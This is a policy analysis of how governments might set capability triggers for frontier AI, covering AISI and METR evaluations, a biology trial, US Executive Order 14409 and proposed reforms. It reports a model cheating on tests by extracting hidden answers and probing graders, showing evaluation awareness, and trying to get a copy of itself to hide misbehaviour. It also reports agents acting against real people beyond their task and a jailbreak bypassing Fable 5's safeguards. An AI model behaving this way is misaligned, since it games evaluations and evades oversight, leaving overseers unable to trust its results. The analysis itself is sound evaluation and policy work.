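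A government also has to decide what to do when an interval includes the threshold. Neither Mythos result would have triggered a response under a rule that requires the whole interval to be above 50 percent. If the government instead acts when any part of the interval reaches 50 percent, two successes in ten would be enough, and the April result would have triggered a response. OpenAI took this more cautious approach in August, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

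A 50 percent success threshold may be too high, since a model that succeeds only 11 percent of the time would probably succeed at least once in ten attempts if none were noticed.

Outsiders can do these calculations because AISI's counts are public. The US government's benchmark for cyber ability is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch its errors.

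### How to score a model that cheats

The intervals account for luck, but calculating them assumes agreement on what counts as a success. METR (2026) found this hard to settle in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

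By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that METR would use to grade its work. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
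|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

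How to score a run in which a model cheats depends on what a government wants to know. If the question is whether the model can complete a long software project, METR's standard method of giving no credit makes sense, because a stolen answer doesn't show that ability. The method could still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. A government worried about hacking should pay attention to an exploit that reveals hidden tests, even if it earns no credit. Ideally, testers would close the loophole and run the task again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help too.

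METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and that its software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but a government wants a trigger partly to detect models that break the trend, and it can't do that by assuming the trend has continued.

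OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a test can miss an ability

Tests most often underestimate a model because of weak elicitation. AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, where it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so an official who took the limited score as GPT-5.5's maximum would have underestimated it on that task.

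A budget of 100 million tokens was not enough for AISI to find Mythos Preview's limit on The Last Ones, because the model was still making progress as the budget ran low. The harness can affect scores just as much as the budget, as Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. AISI thinks better software, a larger budget or human guidance could also improve the Zero Energy results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

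Testers can reduce this problem by trying several budgets and harnesses and reporting the score for each. If the score stops rising as they spend more, a failure is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a failure shows only that the model can't do the task within that budget.

A second reason is that a model may recognise it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model might deliberately perform below its ability, or behave more carefully than in normal use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't mean that it hid its abilities. Its cheating tended to raise its score, whereas a model trying to look harmless would lower it.

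METR is more concerned about later models. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed such open misconduct. If a future model shows much less misbehaviour, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think outsiders can tell which by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

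The model's written reasoning is one useful source of evidence for testers. OpenAI gave METR access to the raw version, and METR says OpenAI avoids training the model on what that reasoning contains, so that the model is under less pressure to conceal its intentions. Testers might see the model discuss the test there. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its behaviour, so reasoning that never mentions a test is weaker evidence than reasoning that does.

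### Why a simulated attack can be too easy

The Last Ones had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. Suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chance of reaching the end unnoticed would be

0.95³² ≈ 19 percent.

A model that finished 60 percent of its attempts on the undefended network would then finish only about 12 percent. Real defenders are more likely to notice some steps than others, and a model might learn to avoid detection, but even mediocre monitoring could make a long attack much less likely to succeed.

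Zero Energy was more realistic because it had automated protection against malicious software, but it still had no security team. According to Help Net Security, AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

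Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside assessment, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", so the results don't necessarily conflict. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, although Astra did better at finding and exploiting flaws. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore be smaller on a network with alert defenders than it was on Zero Energy.

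The UK National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review Zero Energy's security design, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But a test without defenders exaggerates the danger only for organisations that have good defenders. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies by themselves.

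Epoch AI describes another argument from sceptics, that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, even though it did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-5.5's ability, because criminals have to get past safeguards that testers can switch off and may need time to learn how to use a model.

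### A biology trial with human beginners

A computer can score a hacking test automatically, but biology also requires hands-on work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

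Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the trial found no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the sequence.

The results showed some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. For growing cells, one of the core tasks, the success rate was 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of the AI group also reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success less likely or more than twice as likely.

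The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on the full sequence. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete it, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Elicitation was also weak, because the beginners had to work out for themselves how to get help from the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model an image to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Weak elicitation is realistic if the threat is an ordinary beginner, but a determined group might use the models much better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

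AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Writing a plan and carrying it out are different skills, so both findings could be right. A government that tested only the written plans might overestimate how much AI helps an untrained person finish the lab work.

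The trial's participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 gave these beginners much less practical help than their scores on written biology tests suggested. It can't show that models from late 2026 give as little. The older models often recommended the wrong materials, and later ones might do so less often. The need for practical skill will probably change more slowly, though better visual guidance could reduce it too.

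Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A trial like this is too slow to trigger a response, but it would be more useful for checking faster tests. If researchers repeated it every year or two, they could learn which scores on a written test correspond to real help in the laboratory, and officials could then use the written test to judge each new model.

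### How large a margin a threshold needs

Hacking is the easiest ability to track over time. AISI uses its shorter hacking tasks to calculate an 80 percent time horizon. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data on software tasks, which was 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

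If ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 month | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Suppose a government tests the best models every six months, and one of them is just below the dangerous level on the day of the test. By the next test, the best model could be about 2.4 times over that level if ability doubles every 4.7 months, or 2.8 times over if it doubles every 4. The government therefore needs to act at a lower level than the one it fears. If *D* is the dangerous level, *g* the gap between tests and *r* the time needed to confirm a result and respond, it should act at

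*W* = *D* / 2^((*g* + *r*)/*d*).

If models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a human 40 hours, a government that tests every six months and responds at once should act well before they reach that length. It should act when models can complete tasks of about 17 hours if the task length doubles every 4.7 months, or about 14 hours if it doubles every 4 months. If the government also needs two months to respond, those thresholds fall to about 12 and 10 hours.

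Measurement error requires a further margin. On METR's standard scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, but the interval's upper end was 40 hours, about 3.5 times as high. To allow for an error of that size, a government would have to act at less than 3 hours instead of 10. Even the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times that level. A margin this large would probably cause so many false alarms that officials would start to ignore them.

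More frequent tests are a better solution. With monthly tests, two months to respond and a doubling time of 4 months, the government could act when measured ability reaches about 24 hours instead of 10, before allowing for measurement error. It could also reduce that error by running more attempts and adding more long tasks. AISI's longest hacking task takes a human 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take 8 hours or more, so its current tasks are too short to measure a 40-hour ability.

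These calculations assume a steady trend, and AISI warns that its trend line is not a prediction. A government that relied on the 8-month estimate in November 2025 would have allowed for task length to grow 1.7 times in six months, while the later estimate implied 2.4 times. Ability can also jump from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, for example, but both Astra models always did. A margin based on average growth can't guarantee warning of such a jump. Task length also doesn't measure danger directly, so a model that can complete tasks 2.4 times as long is not necessarily 2.4 times as dangerous.

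Tests that award partial credit would give officials a better chance of anticipating a jump in capability. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a 32-step test, but AISI found that it completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April.

Testing on a fixed calendar also works poorly, because models change between releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier version had failed to complete a few weeks before. Developers could test a model at several points in training, and again whenever they gave it much better tools or a larger computing budget. Warning time matters more when a similar open-weight model may follow within four to seven months, the lag that AISI found for hacking.

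Testers also need time to build tests that are hard enough. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and that the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI published that result about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Sometimes testing stops. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around the start of October. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during that pause. A trigger therefore needs a rule for periods when nobody can run a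 valid test. If the rule treats untested models as safe, a developer could avoid the trigger by releasing a dangerous model during a break in testing.

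## Who decides: the US designation of covered frontier models

The most important real example of a trigger based on a security capability is US Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the order, which doesn't mention AGI, officials measure how well a model can hack, and a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

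Under the order, the director of the NSA designates covered frontier models, but other officials made the most important decisions that summer. In the order's first month, before the designation process was ready, they limited access to new models from Anthropic through export controls and from OpenAI through a request to the company.

### What the order provides

The US government already had a civilian testing programme. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the NIST centre, then called CAISI, test unreleased models for risks to national security and public safety. Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. An analyst at Georgetown University told CNN that the centre had far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies.

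The order gave the leading role to the NSA instead. Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, sets out a process with six steps:

1. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They determine the threshold at which a model should count as a covered frontier model.
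3. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the definition.
5. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
6. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to have the model early.

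The third step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the NSA director makes the final decision on each model. On either reading, the other officials only advise.

The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as a review before public release. A developer could show a model to the government on 1 March, give it to banks and software companies on 31 March, and release it to the public at any time after that. The order doesn't set a minimum time for partners to have the model before public release, and it gives officials no power to stop the release once the 30 days are over.

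The designation is also meant to help defenders. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access gives such organisations time to repair their systems, much as Project Glasswing did for Anthropic's partners.

All of this is voluntary. The section ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That statement applies only to "this section", so officials keep the powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

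### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used one of those other powers ten days later. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises other developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

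The legal basis for the order was export control. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction therefore worked as a licence requirement, although it came ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing.

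Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The government said it issued the order because a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar ones. It called the order a possible "misunderstanding", according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute.

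Anthropic's comparison with other models doesn't settle whether the order was justified, because the same kind of jailbreak does more harm on a model that has more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards. To judge the order, outsiders would need to know what Fable did once the partner had bypassed its safeguards, and how that compared with what rival models would do.

Accounts put the withdrawal at 18 or 19 days, depending on which event they count to. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July. The department had already let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations from 28 June.

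Lutnick also wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The last promise went well beyond the jailbreak, giving the government a say in Anthropic's later releases before the voluntary framework was complete.

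This episode was a poor test of the order's own trigger. Officials already knew Mythos was highly capable at hacking, and were responding instead to evidence that more people could use that ability than Anthropic had intended. That is a question of risk. The order's benchmark measures capability, so a designation would not have shown when Fable's safeguards had failed.

By 23 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over whether Anthropic was a risk to the government's supply chain, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The NSA was supposed to judge the most capable hacking models, and Mythos 5 was one of them.

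### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release, and that it had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements.

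It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests that the company told officials about a list, while Gold describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". According to The Indian Express, Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government picking customers.

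OpenAI agreed to the limits, so they were not legally a licensing requirement. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what officials would have done if the company had refused. But the government had just shut foreign users out of a competitor's models, and the Center for American Progress argues plausibly that this made the request hard to decline.

| Part of the trigger | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
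|---|---|---|---|
| What officials considered | Hacking ability | A way around Fable's safeguards | "Advanced capabilities" |
| Threshold | Classified | None published | None published |
| Who decided | NSA director | Commerce Department | White House and OpenAI |
| Response | Up to 30 days' government access, then trusted partners | Export licence for all foreign nationals | Limited release for about two weeks |

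### A framework that few people have read

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies.

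Lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

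Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency was seeking "access to all the models". He did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He also did not confirm that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the 30-day arrangement was fully running (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026).

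By "all the models", Kosiba meant models the NSA wants to use as well as those it wants to test. Under a separate directive from June, defence and intelligence agencies must get the most capable models to their staff quickly and avoid relying on one supplier. The NSA is therefore both an evaluator of these models and a customer for them. Using a model every day can help the agency evaluate it, because staff learn what it can do. But the NSA may be tempted to delay others' access to a model it wants for its own operations, or to assess a supplier it needs too leniently.

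### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement is voluntary too, but it leaves most decisions to the companies. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and review by an independent committee of its board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

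The accord covers more dangers than the executive order. Its controls are meant to address biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and to stop models from gaining access to systems unexpectedly. But it has no capability threshold, and no official has to make a finding. Arnold & Porter suggests that the accord could still gain some force over time, because such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

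The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the first board review by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The president's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the same time.

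Congress could replace these arrangements with law. Three bills from its members propose quite different triggers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describe the bills' main terms.

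| Bill | What brings a system or company under the bill | Who acts | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training compute, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | Department of Homeland Security | A slowdown or shutdown order after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; duties rise with the developer's size | Developers, auditors and the Commerce Department | Risk assessments, audits and incident reports |
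| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training with at least 10^25 operations, adjusted annually | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A pause until safety rules are ready, and a ban on superintelligence |

The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials the clearest power to respond, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't have covered that attack, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The revenue condition may leave another gap, since a new system has no earnings from the year before.

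The superintelligence ban comes closest to using AGI as a trigger. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, so the new department would face all the problems of measuring general ability. The definition also covers AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whether or not it is good at most other things. Nobody could train or modify a model above the compute line until the department was fully staffed and had issued its rules.

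None of the three bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, both well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrive in January.

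### The case for secrecy and discretion

Hickok opposes much of the order but explains why the benchmark is classified. If adversaries could study it, they could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. For example, if the tests covered attacks on office networks but not on the equipment that runs water systems, a foreign intelligence service that knew this could concentrate on water systems. It would also have reason to expect that American officials had underestimated what AI could do there.

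Secrecy also protects the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail them, and even an honest developer might accidentally train on published answers in its internet data. Some of the best tests may depend on flaws that only the government knows about and can't publish without helping attackers.

The argument for discretion is that AI changes faster than rules. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. A threshold that took a year to amend would be badly out of date by then. The jailbreak of Fable 5 shows another need for discretion, because officials learned about a danger that a list of model abilities might not have included. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's strongest critics, accepts that the executive branch may need to act against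 a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

These are good reasons to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact passing score, but much weaker reasons to hide the framework. An adversary gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, how the government chooses trusted partners or where a company can appeal. The White House has also weakened the security argument by leaving the framework unclassified.

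### The case against

The first complaint is that developers need to plan. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review. The order lets companies ask, but asking an intelligence agency is easier for those that already have cleared staff and regular meetings at the White House. Hickok also points out that even a model's own developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearance.

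Stan concludes that secrecy favours the large firms that have read the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Officials sensibly started with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies most likely to build a covered model soon. The advantage becomes unfair if smaller companies must later follow rules that they can't read and that their competitors helped to write.

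A second complaint is that officials could use the process to reward friends and punish enemies. When the administration imposed the export controls, it was also trying to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. Hickok quotes a post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or delaying a company when his family has invested in its competitor.

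This doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation. Officials had a specific security concern, lifted the controls within three weeks, and also asked OpenAI, with which they had no comparable feud, to limit its release. But they published no threshold and no detailed reasons, so it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was fair. A company that suspected unfair treatment would have little evidence to support its case.

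The same lack of information prevents Congress and the public from checking the NSA's work. Hickok finds that the order neither requires unclassified summaries to Congress nor gives a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She also expects freedom of information requests to fail. Several senators have had to write letters asking for basic information about the framework. The Federation of American Scientists argues that people shouldn't have to accept conclusions about AI on "institutional faith" alone.

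Even the older, civilian programme became less open. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the NIST centre to stop publishing its model assessments, but the centre has since published at least one, on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

Customers also have reason to want clearer rules. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks learned in June that the government could cut off an important supplier without warning. Hickok expects foreign businesses to hesitate to depend on American models that might suddenly become unavailable. A security measure could therefore weaken the American lead in AI that the administration is trying to protect.

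### A public screen with classified tests behind it

De Mooy proposes separating what the government publishes from what it keeps secret, modeled on US export controls. For decades, those rules have listed public thresholds for encryption (based on key length) and computer hardware, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

An encryption key is a secret number made of bits (0s and 1s). A key of *n* bits can take 2^*n* values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key can take about 1.1 trillion values, and a 56-bit key can take 65,536 times as many. An exporter could tell whether a rule applied by counting the bits in its product's key, without learning how quickly the government could break the code.

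A similar arrangement for AI might work like this:

1. The government publishes a screen, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a public hacking test.
2. A developer compares its model with the screen and notifies the government if the model exceeds it.
3. The NSA runs its classified tests on the models that the screen has caught.
4. The NSA director decides whether each one is a covered frontier model and gives the developer written reasons.

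The developer still wouldn't know the final threshold, but it would know whether to expect a review and could plan its release around the delay. Congress could also check whether officials had reviewed every model above the screen, including those from companies they favored.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect, because engineers choose the exact length of a key, while developers often discover a model's hacking ability only after training. Compute is easier to count in advance, but De Mooy accepts that it is only a rough guide to danger, partly because a final stage of training that uses little compute can change what a model can do. She would therefore use compute only to decide which models to examine, and would add checks on later changes to a model and a power to update the criteria.

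The screen should be well below the level that worries officials. Suppose it catches 12 models a year and the classified tests find that 3 are dangerous. The developers of the other 9 lose up to 30 days each, which is annoying but bearable. If a higher screen caught only 2 of the dangerous models, the third would reach the public without review. However, a low screen requires more testers, and the government is already short of them.

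De Mooy would also set a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model by default. To delay the release further, officials would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons. This would prevent a voluntary review from becoming an indefinite delay. But testers might run out of time through no fault of the developer, as could have happened when the British institute suspended its most dangerous cyber tests in August. A default release would be safer if officials could extend the deadline once for a technical failure, with notice to Congress.

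She also proposes appeals to a different authority and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. These figures would reveal nothing about the tests. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic has also called for a statutory process. In an emergency like the one officials thought they faced in June, such a law would work better than the voluntary framework, which relies on the developer's cooperation.

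### What a cyber trigger leaves out

The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would never become a covered frontier model. The NIST centre tests for biological and chemical risks, and the signatories of the accord have promised controls on them, but neither arrangement has a stated threshold that would bring a model to a senior official for a decision.

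The simplest fix would be to add a biological benchmark, though the NSA would be an odd choice to run it. The agency's experience is in codes and computer networks, and it would have to rely on outside specialists to judge whether a laboratory protocol would work. The order could keep one process and name a different lead agency for each danger.

Loss of control is harder to fit into the process. The cyber benchmark might identify a model able to break out of its developer's computers, but not one inclined to do so. The timing is also a problem. The 30-day review is meant for the period just before a developer shares a model with partners, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal tests. The order lets developers consult the government about models "under development", but they choose whether and when.

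The largest gap may be within cybersecurity itself. In August, the White House told leading developers that open-weight models would be outside the testing programme, according to ExecutiveGov. The text of the order does not require this. The exclusion has some logic, because a process for choosing trusted partners makes little sense for a model that anyone can download. But testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models than for any other kind, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

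## Which response should follow a crossing

Under Executive Order 14409, a model that passes the classified threshold triggers one kind of response, which is early access for the government and then for trusted partners. This response is mild enough to justify on modest evidence. Officials would want stronger evidence before stopping a company from selling its model, and stronger still before using emergency powers. If a government tied every response to the same threshold, it would often overreact if the threshold were low and warn defenders too late if it were high.

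### Responses in order of cost

The table runs roughly from responses that are cheap and easy to undo to those that are expensive or hard to undo.

| Response | Main cost | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying officials | Staff time and some commercial secrets | Yes, though nobody can take back the information |
| Government testing | Skilled testers and a short delay | Yes |
| Early access for defenders | More people who could leak or misuse the model | Mostly |
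| Tighter security for model weights | Expensive data centres and slower research | Mostly, but not the spending |
| Limits on release | Lost sales, and lost benefits to users | Yes, unless customers have left |
| Export controls | Lost trade and possible retaliation | In law, but foreign buyers may not return |
| Emergency powers | Interrupted services and the risk of abuse | Partly, since later governments may copy the precedent |
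| Talks with rival states | Disclosures and concessions | Not once a rival has learned something |

Talks come last even though meetings are cheap, because a government can't complete them alone or retract what it reveals.

Security for model weights (the parameters that make up a model) has to start early, even though it is expensive, because it is useless once a thief has copied them. *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino, 2026), a playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that highly capable states and criminals could exploit weaknesses in most frontier companies' current security. It suggests starting with a small pilot of "secure inference" (running models under strong protections) to learn whether the measures work and what they cost.

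Rosen and Covino think that schemes that give defenders early access, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, give them an advantage only if agencies share what they learn quickly enough for others to repair their software. For example, a bank that finds a flaw in a widely used program protects only itself if nobody tells the hospitals that run the same program.

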